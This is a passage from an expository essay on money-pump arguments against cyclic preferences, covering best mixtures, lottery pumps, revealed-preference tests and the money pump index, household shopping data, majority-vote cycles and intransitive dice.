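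*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) applies the model to 100 delegates who must divide a national budget. Proposal A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. A fourth proposal, D, loses heavily to A and C but beats B by 10. If we use the margins as strengths of preference, the best mixture is 1/6 A, 1/6 B and 2/3 C. It gives education 25% of the budget, transport 26.7%, health 30% and the military 18.3%. Withdrawing D does not change the mixture.

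Here the mixture is physical, because each department receives a definite sum. But Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that the model can't allow for diminishing returns from spending more on one department, or for departments working better together. Similarly, the teacher's months might not be worth their simple average to her. She might enjoy the variety, or find that two months in C are too short to be worth the move.

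### Does the best mixture stop the pump?

Brandl and Brandt argue that an agent with cyclic preferences can avoid the pump if it can choose from all the mixtures of the three goods, because it would pick the best one and have no reason to exchange it later. In their view, the pump works by splitting this one choice into three separate choices between pairs. They also cite Fishburn's complaint that the pump "applies transitive thinking", in the form of money, to an intransitive world. That complaint has little force, because the pump requires only that the agent dislike losing money.

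Their main point is correct, but it assumes that a mixture is available. The letting agent offers the teacher only two towns at a time. She could toss a coin to decide whether to accept, but that wouldn't help. Between A and C, she prefers C to every mixture of the two, so she takes C.

Her preferences also give her no reason to move to the best mixture. If she lives in A, she would pay for C but not for the mixture, because it ties with A. To choose the mixture, she has to notice where the trades she wants are leading and decide to stop.

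The same dispute arose in the comments on Armstrong's (2009) LessWrong post *Money pumping*, which argued that agents are open to money pumps only to the extent that they violate the axioms of expected utility. A commenter objected that an agent with cyclic preferences may have a best mixture and could choose that. Armstrong replied that he could still pump such an agent if he were the only trader and offered only the pure goods, but admitted that these conditions were restrictive.

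He could have given a stronger reply by using a distinction from his post. A strong money pump returns both traders to the same holdings, including any lottery tickets, without any lottery being drawn, so the exploiter can repeat it at once. A weak money pump returns the agent to where it would have been without trading, but lotteries may have been drawn along the way, and the exploiter needs a new lottery to repeat it. By Armstrong's definition, a strong pump needs only one strict preference in a loop, and the other trades can be ties. The teacher's best mixture ties with A and with C, and she strictly prefers C to A, so the best mixture is itself part of a strong pump.

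### A small bribe

To see what the teacher could lose, suppose a dollar counts as one unit of preference strength. She would then pay up to $3 to move from A to C, and any bonus would break a tie.

| Trade | She then has | Cash, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | the best mixture | $0 |
| takes A with a 10-cent bonus | A | +$0.10 |
| pays $2.90 to move from A to C | C | −$2.80 |
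| takes the mixture back with a 10-cent bonus | the best mixture | −$2.70 |

She wants each of these trades when she judges it by itself. While she holds a pure good, the letting agent can also trade her through the cycle as often as he likes, charging her up to $6 per cycle, before he trades her back to the mixture.

This weakness arises whatever the strengths of her preferences. A mixture scores zero against itself, and this zero is the weighted average of its scores against each good in it. A best mixture has no negative scores, so all of these scores must be zero, and it ties with every good it contains.

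The teacher can be pumped even if she has foresight, because the upfront pump from an earlier section needs only a small change. She holds the best mixture and knows that the series ends as soon as she accepts an offer.

1. Pay $2 and keep the mixture.
2. Swap the mixture and $2.50 for C.
3. Swap the mixture for A and a 10-cent bonus.

She would accept the last offer because of the bonus, so refusing the second would leave her with A and 10 cents. She prefers C to that even after paying $2.50, so she would accept the second offer. Refusing the first would then leave her with C and $2.50 less. She is indifferent between the mixture and C, and keeping the mixture costs only $2, so she pays the $2. The letting agent never has to pay the bonus.

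She can limit her losses by making only small changes to the mixture. Suppose she compares three schedules that each devote nine tenths of the year to the best mixture and the remaining tenth to A, B or C. The best mixture ties with everything, so only the remaining tenths affect the comparison, and each preference is a hundredth as strong as before. Her preferences still form a cycle, but a lap costs her at most 6 cents instead of $6.

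Becker and colleagues identify when such ties do not arise. They call a preference strictly maximal if the agent prefers every best mixture to every mixture that isn't best. In the skew-symmetric model, this happens exactly when some group of goods tie with each other and the agent prefers them to all the rest. The condition therefore fails when a best mixture blends the goods of a cycle.

They also show the problems such ties can cause in a market where three agents spend equal budgets on chances of getting goods. One agent prefers B to A and A to C, and is indifferent between B and C. It buys equal chances of B and C, which it likes as much as any other lottery over the three goods. The other two agents would both gain if it took C for certain instead, and it is indifferent to the change. But once it held C, it would prefer what either of the others had.

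### After the die is rolled

If the teacher must live in one town all year, she can roll a die and go to A on a 1 or 2, B on a 3, 4 or 5, and C on a 6. Before the roll, she has no reason to trade this lottery for anything else unless someone offers a bonus. After the roll, she would pay to swap her town for one of the others. The lottery therefore protects her only until the roll, while the physical mixture can protect her all year.

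Lotteries also create opportunities for a weak pump. Suppose the letting agent has two tickets that depend on the same roll of a die.

| Roll | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | What she would pay to swap Ticket 2's town for Ticket 1's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | A | B | up to $1 |
| 4 or 5 | B | C | up to $2 |
| 6 | C | A | up to $3 |

On every roll, she prefers the town she would get from Ticket 1, yet before the roll she prefers Ticket 2. In the model, her preference between tickets depends only on her chance of each town, and by the formula above Ticket 2 beats Ticket 1 by 1/6. If she has Ticket 1, she will pay up to about 16 cents to exchange it for Ticket 2. After the roll, she will pay at least another dollar to get the town that Ticket 1 would have given her.

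Her choice of Ticket 2 violates the dominance principle behind Gustafsson's lottery argument, described earlier. It also violates independence, the axiom that a preference between two prizes doesn't change when the same chance of some third prize is added to both. Armstrong proves that an agent with complete, continuous and transitive preferences can avoid weak pumps only if it satisfies independence. In his construction, which is similar to the one here, the exploiter sells the agent a contract to swap prizes after the draw, then sells it the reverse swap once the draw has taken place.

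A commenter pointed out that this assumes the agent's preferences between the prizes are the same before and after the draw. If the teacher rolled a 1 and received B, she could remember that she had chosen B as part of a ticket she liked, and refuse to move to A. Armstrong notes that an agent can look ahead and compensate for later trades. But if the teacher does this, she is no longer choosing only by how strongly she prefers one town to another.

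Mixtures can create cycles even when the agent's preferences over the goods themselves have none. Suppose an agent ranks four goods A, B, C, D, and all its preferences have a strength of 1. Of two lotteries, it then prefers the one more likely to give the better good.

- It prefers a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of D to C, because the lottery gives the better good 60% of the time.
- It prefers C to a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of D, again by 60% to 40%.
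- It prefers a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of D to a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of D, by 40% to 36%, with a tie in the remaining cases.

Economists call this the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. An exploiter can take money from this agent by trading lottery tickets, but not by trading only pure goods. The agent can still safely stop trading once it holds A for certain, because it strictly prefers that to every other lottery.

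### How many goods the best mixture uses

If a coin flip decides an agent's preference between each pair of goods, and every preference has a strength of 1, the best mixture is unique and always uses an odd number of goods. In 1995 Fisher and Reeves found that, for odd k, the chance that it uses exactly k of n goods is C(n,k)/2^(n−1).

| Goods used, out of ten | Chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 23% |
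| 5 | 49% |
| 7 | 23% |
| 9 | 2% |

The best mixture uses half the goods on average. With a hundred goods, there is about a 95% chance that it uses between 41 and 59. Scott and Fey (2010), in *The Minimal Covering Set in Large Tournaments*, contrast this with cruder rules for choosing from a tournament. They prove that the minimal covering set, a stricter version of the uncovered set, almost never excludes anything when there are many goods, just like the two rules Fey studied earlier.

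A covering set is a group of goods that gives a reason to reject every good outside it, because for each outsider some member beats it and also beats every member that the outsider beats. The outsider must therefore lose to every member that beats this one. In a large random tournament, many members beat any given member, and an outsider almost never loses to all of them, so the only covering set is usually the whole collection.

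The best mixture is more selective because it depends on all the comparisons together. The agent strictly prefers it to each good it leaves out. Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, shows that Fisher and Reeves's formula also holds for many ways of drawing the strengths at random, including independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. The formula holds even if the strengths aren't independent, as long as the best mixture is almost always unique and reversing all the preferences between one group of goods and the rest never changes how likely the strengths are. An agent with an underlying ranking doesn't meet the second condition.

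Choosing the best mixture gives these agents little protection against an exploiter who pays bonuses. Unless one good beats all the others, the mixture ties with at least three goods that form a cycle, so a small bonus can draw a short-sighted agent back into the cycle. Every agent that holds its best mixture is safe from an exploiter who never pays a bonus.

### A consumer without a ranking

In 1971 Hugo Sonnenschein proved a similar result in economics, that a consumer with nontransitive preferences can still have a best affordable basket, meaning that the consumer prefers no other affordable basket to it. The proof requires preferences to be convex and continuous. Convexity means that a consumer who prefers each of two baskets to a third also prefers any blend of the two to the third. Continuity means that a preference for one basket over another remains after a small enough change to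 the less preferred one.

Suppose that for every affordable basket there were another that the consumer preferred. By continuity, a finite list of affordable baskets would then include, for every affordable basket, at least one that the consumer preferred to it. We could blend the baskets on the list, in proportions that change gradually with the starting basket, so that the consumer always preferred the blend to the starting basket. But by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous rule that assigns an affordable basket to each affordable basket must assign at least one basket to itself. The consumer would prefer that basket to itself, which is impossible.

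The argument works only if the agent can choose from the whole budget set, including every blend of affordable baskets, so it doesn't apply to Mr S.'s three contracts. *When Non-transitive Relations Take Maxima and Competitive Equilibria Can't Be Beat* generalises the theorem and uses it to prove that an economy can reach equilibrium even if its consumers have no rankings.

Shafer's *The Nontransitive Consumer* (1974) builds a theory of demand on this idea. A single continuous function gives the consumer's preference between any two baskets, and we can find what the consumer buys by solving a maximisation problem, as in ordinary theory. Like Fishburn's strengths, the function changes sign when the baskets are swapped. But it need not average over the goods in a basket, so it can represent a taste for variety.

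Without convexity, a best basket may not exist. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano, 2022) gives an example of a consumer who makes three shopping trips with $22 to spend on each.

| Trip | Prices of the three goods | Quantities bought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4, $1, $5 | 4, 1, 1 |
| 2 | $5, $4, $1 | 1, 4, 1 |
| 3 | $1, $5, $4 | 1, 1, 4 |

On the first trip the second basket would have cost only $13, so the consumer seems to prefer the first basket to the second. By the same reasoning, it prefers the second to the third and the third to the first. No two purchases contradict each other, because the third basket would have cost $25 on the first trip, more than the consumer spent, and the same kind of reasoning applies to the other pairs.

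Convex preferences can't explain these choices. On each trip the consumer could have bought 2.1 units of every good for $21, so it likes each of its three baskets at least as much as that bundle. An equal blend of the three baskets contains 2 units of every good. If preferences were convex, the consumer would like the blend at least as much as the bundle, even though the blend contains less of every good.

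Now suppose every good costs $3⅓ and the consumer again has $22. Each old basket costs $20, so whatever the consumer buys, it could have bought any of the three instead. To avoid contradicting an earlier purchase, the new basket must have cost more than $22 on every earlier trip. But the new prices are the averages of the old ones, so the basket's average cost on those trips was exactly $22. It therefore can't have cost more than $22 on all of them, and no purchase is consistent with the earlier ones.

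Convex preferences, which reflect a taste for variety, can protect the consumer better than the teacher's averaging does. Suppose that whenever the consumer likes two different baskets at least as much as a third, it strictly prefers any blend of them to the third. Its best affordable basket then can't tie with another affordable basket, because the consumer would prefer a blend of the two, which it could also afford. An exploiter would have to pay more than a token bonus to move the consumer to a very different basket.

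However, the basket is best only among those the consumer can afford at the going prices. An exploiter can offer other terms, as he did with the jam and bread in the previous section, and lead the consumer through a series of trades, each of which it sees as an improvement, that together lose it money. Sonnenschein's theorem guarantees that a best basket exists for each budget, but it doesn't rule out cycles among baskets from different budgets.

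## Shoppers who buy at market prices

So far we have stipulated each agent's preferences. With real shoppers, we usually know only what they bought and what it cost. *GARP for Kids*, a study of how children choose, credits Paul Samuelson with showing in 1938 that we can study rational choice from such observations, without referring to utility.

A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another would have cost no more reveals that she likes the first at least as much as the other. If the other basket was strictly cheaper, she reveals a strict preference, because she could have bought it and spent the change on something extra. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any cycle of these preferences in which at least one is strict. The consumer with $22 in the last section violates GARP, although no two of that consumer's purchases contradict each other. Sidney Afriat proved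 in 1967 that a list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when it fits some continuous, increasing and concave utility function.

### Selling a shopper her own baskets

*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader 2026) gives an example with three goods and three shopping trips. The last three columns show each basket's cost at each trip's prices.

| Trip | Prices | Quantities bought | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 |
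|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2, $1, $4 | 1, 1, 2 | $11 (bought) | $8 | $15 |
| 2 | $2, $3, $1 | 1, 2, 1 | $7 | $9 (bought) | $8 |
| 3 | $2, $4, $3 | 1, 1, 3 | $12 | $13 | $15 (bought) |

On the first trip the shopper paid $11 for basket 1 when she could have had basket 2 for $8. On the second trip she paid $9 for basket 2 when she could have had basket 1 for $7. So she has revealed a strict preference for each basket over the other.

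An exploiter who starts with basket 1 in stock can profit from this. At the first trip's prices, he sells her basket 1 for $11 and buys basket 2 from the shop for $8. At the second trip's prices, he sells her basket 2 for $9 and buys basket 1 for $7. He ends with his original stock and $5 more. He would still profit if the cycle included a tie, because he would break even on that trade and gain on another.

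Unlike Mr S., this shopper pays the exploiter no more than she would have paid in the shop. But as Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) point out in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, a shopper in her position could have saved money by buying the same baskets in a different order. Here, she would have spent $5 less if she had bought basket 2 on the first trip and basket 1 on the second. This is a saving only if she doesn't mind when she gets each basket.

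Kader's interpretation is closer to the original pump. The first purchase shows that she would pay at least $3 to upgrade from basket 2 to basket 1, and the second shows that she would pay at least $2 to change back. Someone who charged her for both changes would again make $5. This assumes that she would still pay $3 for the upgrade when the shop's prices are different. Her purchases don't show that, because the same $3 would buy her different things at other prices.

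### The money pump index

A loss of $5 matters more to someone who spends $20 than to someone who spends $2,000. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, therefore divide the exploiter's gain by what the shopper spent on the trips in the cycle. If a cycle runs through purchases 1 to m and back to 1, with prices pᵢ and baskets xᵢ, its money pump index is

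[the sum of pᵢ · (xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁)] / [the sum of pᵢ · xᵢ].

Here pᵢ · xᵢ is what basket i cost when she bought it. Kader's shopper has three cycles.

| Trips in the cycle | Exploiter's gain | Her spending | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | $3 + $2 = $5 | $20 | 25% |
| 2, 3 | $1 + $2 = $3 | $24 | 12.5% |
| 1, 2, 3 | $3 + $1 + $3 = $7 | $35 | 20% |

Trips 1 and 3 alone don't form a cycle, because basket 3 would have cost $15 on trip 1, when she spent only $11. The average over the three cycles is about 19%.

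An older measure, Afriat's efficiency index, measures how far we would have to cut every budget to remove the contradictions. For this shopper the cut is 2/9, or 22%, because basket 1 is then no longer affordable on the second trip, and a smaller cut is enough to remove the smaller contradictions. The method breaks each cycle at its weakest link and ignores the size of the others. Echenique and colleagues show that the two measures can disagree completely. In one version of their example, a consumer spends 10 cents, 10 cents and $1 on three trips. The first two links of the cycle are exact ties, but on the last trip the consumer pays $1 when the first basket would have cost one cent. Any budget cut, however small, breaks the ties, so Afriat's index counts no waste. But the exploiter takes 99 cents out of $1.20, so the money pump index is 82.5%.

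### What 494 households bought

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods, partly so that households that stocked up one week and bought nothing the next would not look inconsistent. They also combined different sizes of the same brand.

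Of the households studied, 396, or 80%, violated GARP. All but one of these had at least one pair of purchases that contradicted each other. But on average a household had only about three contradictory pairs out of a possible 325. The average index was also fairly low, at about 6%, which is about $12.80 for a household with the average monthly food bill of $213. Older, poorer, less educated and smaller households had higher indices.

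Changing tastes could also produce violations, since a household that wants different things in summer and winter may make inconsistent purchases without being confused. But the data showed no seasonal pattern. Even when ice cream was compared with all other food, the average index was 1.5% between summer and winter and 2.2% between winter and spring.

Errors in the recorded prices could also explain the pumps. The researchers used shelf prices, but some households paid less with coupons. So the researchers calculated how large a pump random price errors could create for a consistent household if the errors varied as much as the coupon discounts did. At the usual 5% level, they could not rule out price errors as the explanation for any of the observed pumps. They could rule it out for about 5% of the pumps only by assuming errors a fifth as large.

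They take this as fairly convincing support for rationality. That seems too strong, because the test is lenient by design. It compares each pump with an upper bound on what the errors could cause, so it rejects less often than it should. It shows that coupon noise could be responsible for the pumps, but not that the households were consistent.

Echenique and his co-authors don't claim that anyone was exploiting these households. They call the exploiter a fictional character and take no side in the debate over whether such traders would drive inconsistent shoppers out of the market.

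### Averaging over too many cycles

The researchers examined only cycles of two, three or four purchases. With 26 purchases there are about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles of all lengths. A computer can quickly check whether any of a household's cycles violate GARP and find their largest and smallest index. But Smeulders and colleagues proved in 2013 that computing the average index is NP-hard, so no method can do it quickly for every set of purchases unless a large class of famously difficult problems can also be solved quickly.

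Kader estimates the average by sampling. The method puts the purchases in a random order and turns every run of consecutive purchases into a cycle by joining its end to its start. It also treats every pair of non-consecutive purchases as a cycle. For the order 1, 2, 3, this gives the cycles 1–2, 2–3, 1–2–3 and 1–3, and the method discards the last because it doesn't violate GARP. With n purchases, each order gives (n−1)² cycles to check.

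Short cycles appear in more orders than long ones. In the example, each pair appears in all six orders, but the cycle 1–2–3 appears in only three. The method therefore divides each cycle's weight by the number of orders in which the cycle appears. Kader proves that the weighted average over all orders equals the true average, so a large enough random sample of orders gives a good estimate.

For the 396 inconsistent households, the method gives an average index of 6.07%, compared with 6.10% when counting only cycles of up to four purchases. Kader concludes that leaving out the longer cycles makes almost no difference, but the comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems. With 26 purchases, a particular cycle of three appears in about one in 217 orders, a cycle of four in one in 3,900, and a cycle of five in about one in 72,000. The program stopped after 1,200 orders for most households,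 so it would usually have missed long cycles unless a household had a great many of them. The two figures may therefore agree partly because both come from short cycles. Kader acknowledges that the method would need an impractical number of draws if a household's only violations were in very long cycles.

### The most an exploiter could take

Lanier and colleagues use a total instead of an average. The exploiter may reassign the baskets among the trips in any way. On each trip, he sells the shopper the basket she bought and buys the basket he has assigned to that trip. The total money pump is the most he can gain this way. For Kader's shopper, there are six ways to assign the baskets.

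| Baskets the exploiter buys on trips 1, 2, 3 | His gain |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | $0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | $5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | $3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | −$1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | $7 |
| 3, 1, 2 | $0 |

The total money pump is therefore $7, or 20% of her spending. Unlike the average index, it is easy to compute even for long lists of purchases.

The exploiter can also profit from shoppers who satisfy GARP. Suppose someone buys one unit each of two festive foods when they cost $1 each, and two units of each during the holidays, when they cost $2 each. In the first period, the exploiter buys the large basket for $4 and sells the small one for $2, losing $2. During the holidays, he buys the small basket for $4 and sells the large one for $8, gaining $4, so he makes $2 overall. Yet the shopper hasn't revealed a cycle, because the large basket would have cost more than the shopper spent in the first period. The shopper may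 enjoy the food more during the holidays.

So a total money pump of zero is a stricter condition than GARP. It means that the purchases fit a quasilinear utility function, in which each basket has a fixed worth in money and the shopper maximises that worth minus the cost. The agent with jam and bread behaved this way once its two cross-effects were equal. An extra dollar is worth the same to such a shopper on every trip. Echenique and colleagues also assume this in their statistical test, so they are testing for a stricter kind of consistency than GARP.

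For any fixed set of basket values, we can add up how far each purchase fell short of the best the shopper could have done by those values. Lanier and colleagues prove that the smallest such total, over all reasonable sets of values, equals the total money pump.

They also define a version in which the exploiter may not lose money on any trip. The value of this constrained pump is zero exactly when the purchases satisfy GARP. It is zero for the holiday shopper but still $7 for Kader's shopper, because the exploiter gains on every trip of her longest cycle. It seems the fairer measure of inconsistency, because most people don't value everything the same way all year.

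### More goods, fewer contradictions

Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that if the number of purchases stays fixed, the share of possible choices that violate GARP shrinks exponentially as goods are added. A shopper who chooses at random therefore contradicts herself less often as the number of goods grows.

Suppose half the goods in a shop cost $2 in odd months and $1 in even months, and the other half cost $1 in odd months and $2 in even months. A shopper spends the same amount every month. If she spends a share w of her money on that month's expensive goods, the same basket costs w/2 + 2(1−w) times as much the next month, so she could afford it then only if w is at least two thirds. Her purchases in an odd month and an even month therefore contradict each other only if she spends at least two thirds of her money on the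 expensive goods in both months.

Now let her divide her budget at random, with every possible division equally likely.

| Goods | Chance that she spends two thirds on the dear half | Chance that two purchases violate GARP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 4 | 26% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 14% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 6.5% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 0.006% |

A random division of money between two goods is often very lopsided, but most random divisions among fifty goods spread the money thinly over all of them, so the more expensive half gets roughly half the money. Similarly, getting two thirds heads is common in three coin tosses but very rare in three hundred.

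The general proof works for cycles of any length. It uses the ratio between each good's prices on consecutive trips, with both prices expressed as fractions of what the shopper spent. For any one good, these ratios multiply to 1 around the cycle, since it begins and ends at the same prices. Unless prices move in proportion, the average ratio over all goods must therefore be above 1 at some step. (In the example it is 1.25 at both steps.) An evenly spread basket would be too expensive at that step, so the cycle can exist only if the shopper's basket is weighted heavily enough towards the goods with low ratios. The chance that a random basket meets this condition falls exponentially with the number of goods. A fixed number of purchases allows only a fixed number of cycles, so the chance of any violation falls exponentially too.

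The theorem assumes that no price ratio becomes arbitrarily large or small as goods are added. It also assumes that every possible cycle keeps at least one step where the average ratio is above 1 by some fixed amount. The second assumption matters because adding goods with constant prices would not change the chance of a violation. Those goods would take up part of the shopper's budget but cost the same in both months.

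The result describes the limit as the number of goods grows, and Crawford and Tian note that adding one more good need not lower the chance of a contradiction. But the effect appears quickly in their simulations, which use price variation similar to that in the grocery purchases of 2,100 Denver households. With ten purchases, over 90% of random choices satisfied GARP with 9 goods, and over 95% with 11. With fifty purchases, it took 20 goods to reach 95%. Contradictions are more common when prices vary less. With 25 purchases, halving the spread of prices (on a logarithmic scale) raised the number of goods needed for a 90% pass rate from 14 to 42.

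Researchers can make the test stricter by assuming that shoppers have separate tastes for separate groups of goods, such as drinks and cereals. Purchases must then satisfy GARP within each group as well as overall. With 24 goods and ten purchases, random choices passed the ordinary test 99.96% of the time. With three groups of eight goods, they passed at most 73% of the time, and with six groups of four, at most 7%. But a shopper who fails the stricter test may have consistent preferences that don't divide goods into those groups.

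### More purchases, more contradictions

If we observe more purchases while the number of goods stays fixed, random shoppers start to fail. Suppose we observe the shop with odd and even months for longer, with equal numbers of each. The baskets she buys in odd months all cost the same at odd-month prices, so they tie with each other, and the even-month baskets tie in the same way. A lopsided basket from any odd month and one from any even month are therefore enough to complete a cycle.

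| Goods | 2 purchases | 20 purchases | 100 purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 63% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 24% | 93% |
| 50 | 0.006% | 0.6% | 11% |

The figures are the chances that her purchases violate GARP. They rise to 100% as she makes more purchases from any fixed number of goods, and they fall to 0% as the shop adds goods for any fixed number of purchases.

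In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed using random choices to check such tests. We give the real shoppers' budgets and prices to imaginary shoppers who choose at random, and count how many violate GARP. If few do, passing the test is very weak evidence that real shoppers have consistent preferences.

Echenique and colleagues ran Bronars's check on their 494 households. On average, only three or four of the random households violated GARP, compared with 396 of the real ones. The data cover 375 goods, so a household that divides its budget at random buys a little of nearly everything, and such baskets rarely contradict each other. Real households buy a few favourite brands, and these lopsided baskets are more likely to contradict each other. This difference probably explains much of the gap, so it would be wrong to conclude that people shop less sensibly than they would at random. Echenique and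 colleagues argue that Bronars's check uses the wrong comparison, because random behaviour can look close to rational and there are many other ways to be irrational.

In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite combination, few goods and many purchases. They tracked 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China for 24 months and sorted their purchases into two goods, meat and vegetables. Only 15.5% of the customers had no violations, but on average, cutting their budgets by about 5% would have removed every violation. Simulated random choices on the same budgets were much less consistent, requiring an average cut of less than 10% for only 6% of the customers.

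Chen and colleagues also used a stricter comparison, in which they took each customer's monthly divisions of the budget and shuffled them across months. Only 23% of the customers were more consistent than at least 95% of their own shuffled records. The rest beat the uniformly random shopper largely because their habits were steady, and there is little evidence that they responded consistently to prices. In an experiment with 22 choices between risky investments, 77% of the same people passed the equivalent test, but consistency in the experiment barely predicted consistency in the supermarket.

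### Why the atomic goods came out differently

With atomic goods and coin-flip preferences, adding goods made a cycle almost certain, but here it makes one almost impossible. Each new atomic good was another item to compare with all the others, and we assumed that the agent had a preference between every pair. In the supermarket, a shopper compares whole baskets, so ten purchases give ten baskets and 45 pairs, whether the shop sells two goods or two thousand.

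Adding goods to the shop changes how many of those pairs we can learn about from her purchases. When she buys a basket, we learn that she likes it at least as much as the others she could have afforded then. With many goods, we often can't compare two random baskets, because each would have been too expensive when she bought the other. If she spent much more on one trip, we may learn that she prefers that trip's basket, but probably not the reverse. We therefore lack the comparisons needed to complete a cycle.

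Suppose we asked her to choose between every two of her ten baskets, with no prices involved. If she tossed a coin each time, the chance that her choices formed a ranking would be about one in ten million, the same as for ten atomic goods. But if she had filled those baskets at random in a shop with a few dozen goods and prices as varied as those in Denver, her receipts would almost certainly satisfy GARP. Similarly, a consumer whose exchange rates fail the integrability condition could shop for years without producing a contradictory pair of receipts, and an exploiter who had only the receipts wouldn't know which trades to offer.

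## Committees, people and language models

A committee can have cyclic preferences even if every member ranks the options consistently. This can happen, for example, when three people choose a site for an office by taking a majority vote on each pair of sites.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Bob | B | C | A |
| Cara | C | A | B |

Ann and Cara prefer A to B, Ann and Bob prefer B to C, and Bob and Cara prefer C to A. The committee's preferences therefore form a cycle, with a two-to-one majority at every step. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If each majority would spend a little of the committee's money to get its way, an exploiter can lead the committee round the three sites as the department head led Mr S. round the three posts.

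### How often majorities cycle

Suppose each committee member has a random ranking, with every order equally likely. With three members and three options, 12 of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or 5.6%. In a very large committee the chance is 8.8%, still well below the 25% for an agent that flips coins, because some of the members' consistency carries over to the group. If a large committee prefers A to B and B to C, there is about a 78% chance that it also prefers A to C, compared with 50% for coin flips.

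This advantage eventually disappears as options are added. Fey reports a 1981 theorem by C. E. Bell that, with random voters, the probability that majority votes lead from every option to every other tends to 1 as the number of options grows. With coin flips, this probability also tends to 1, but much faster. One sign of this difference is how often some option beats all the others, since a committee that reaches such an option has no reason to leave it.

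| Options | Chance that one beats all the others, coin flips | The same, majority of many random voters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 | 2% | 51% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 9% |

An option that stands high in many rankings tends to win its vote against every other option, whereas coin flips favour no option in advance. A large committee also has fewer three-step cycles, with an average of about 10 among ten options, compared with 30 for coin flips.

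### Dividing money

Real voters often agree about how the options are arranged. If the only question is how much to spend, and each member prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, the middle member's ideal beats every other amount and there is no cycle.

This protection usually fails when the committee must decide two or more amounts at once. Fey cites Charles Plott's 1967 result that such a committee almost never has an option that beats all the others, and Richard McKelvey's 1976 result that a series of majority votes can almost always lead from any policy to any other. "Almost" is meant here in the volume sense. With an odd number of members, exceptions occur only when the members' ideal policies balance exactly.

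A committee is easy to exploit when it is dividing a sum of money. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara have $100 each, and an outside chair proposes new divisions and keeps whatever is left over.

| Proposal | Ann | Bob | Cara | Chair | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | $100 | $100 | $100 | $0 | |
| 1 | $140 | $140 | $0 | $20 | Ann, Bob |
| 2 | $170 | $0 | $70 | $60 | Ann, Cara |
| 3 | $80 | $80 | $80 | $60 | Bob, Cara |

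Each proposal makes two members richer, but after three votes everyone has lost $20. The members could avoid this by looking ahead, or by agreeing in advance to reject every proposal. Without a binding agreement, Bob can't stop Ann from joining Cara in the second vote. Like the husband and wife in Rabinowicz's example, the members lose money because they want different things, although nobody's own preferences are cyclic.

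### Choosing the likely winner

One person can produce the same kind of cycle by choosing whichever option is more likely to turn out better, as in the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox described earlier. The possible outcomes then take the place of the voters. The simplest examples are dice, such as these three, which are based on lotteries in Rubinstein and Segal (2012), *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*.

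| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |

B beats C two times in three, because it rolls a 3 that often. C beats A two times in three, because A rolls a 1 that often. A beats B whenever it rolls a 4, and also when it rolls a 1 and B rolls a 0, so its chance of winning is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. Each die is therefore likely to lose to one of the others. All three average 2, so someone who cared only about the average roll would be indifferent among them.

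We can adjust the chances to make the weakest of the three advantages as large as possible. Let B roll a 3 and A roll a 1, each with probability x. Then B beats C and C beats A with probability x, and A beats B with probability 1 − x². The three probabilities are equal when x = 1 − x², which gives x = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8%. Rubinstein and Segal credit Richard Savage with the proof that no set of three dice can do better.

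Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, defend the preference for likely winners with an example from finance. A fund manager rewards the broker whose portfolio earns more over the year. Their three portfolios are the dice with 1 added to every face and the results read as millions of dollars. Given any two portfolios, a broker who wants the reward should choose the one more likely to earn more than the other, and her choices will form a cycle.

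The example shows that cyclic choices can be sensible, but not that sensible people can be pumped. The broker wants portfolio A when the rival portfolio is B, and wants C when the rival is A. Holding A against B and holding A against C give different chances of the reward, so they are different goods under the rule for distinguishing outcomes in *Money-Pump Arguments*. The broker could be pumped only if she kept paying for swaps without asking which portfolio she would have to beat.

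Cycles are common among random dice as well as carefully chosen ones like those above. In 2016 Brian Conrey and his co-authors considered dice with n faces, each numbered between 1 and n, and with the same total as a die numbered from 1 to n. They conjectured that the chance that three such dice form a cycle tends to one quarter as n grows. A Polymath project, an open online collaboration of mathematicians, later proved this for dice whose faces are drawn one by one. The equal totals are essential because otherwise the die with the higher total would usually win.

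Three random dice therefore behave like three coin flips, but the resemblance does not extend to four dice. Coin flips put four goods in a consistent order 37.5% of the time. For a closely related kind of random dice, Elisabetta Cornacchia and Jan Hązła proved in 2020 that the chance of four dice having a consistent order stays above 37.5% even in the limit.

### Imagining one outcome

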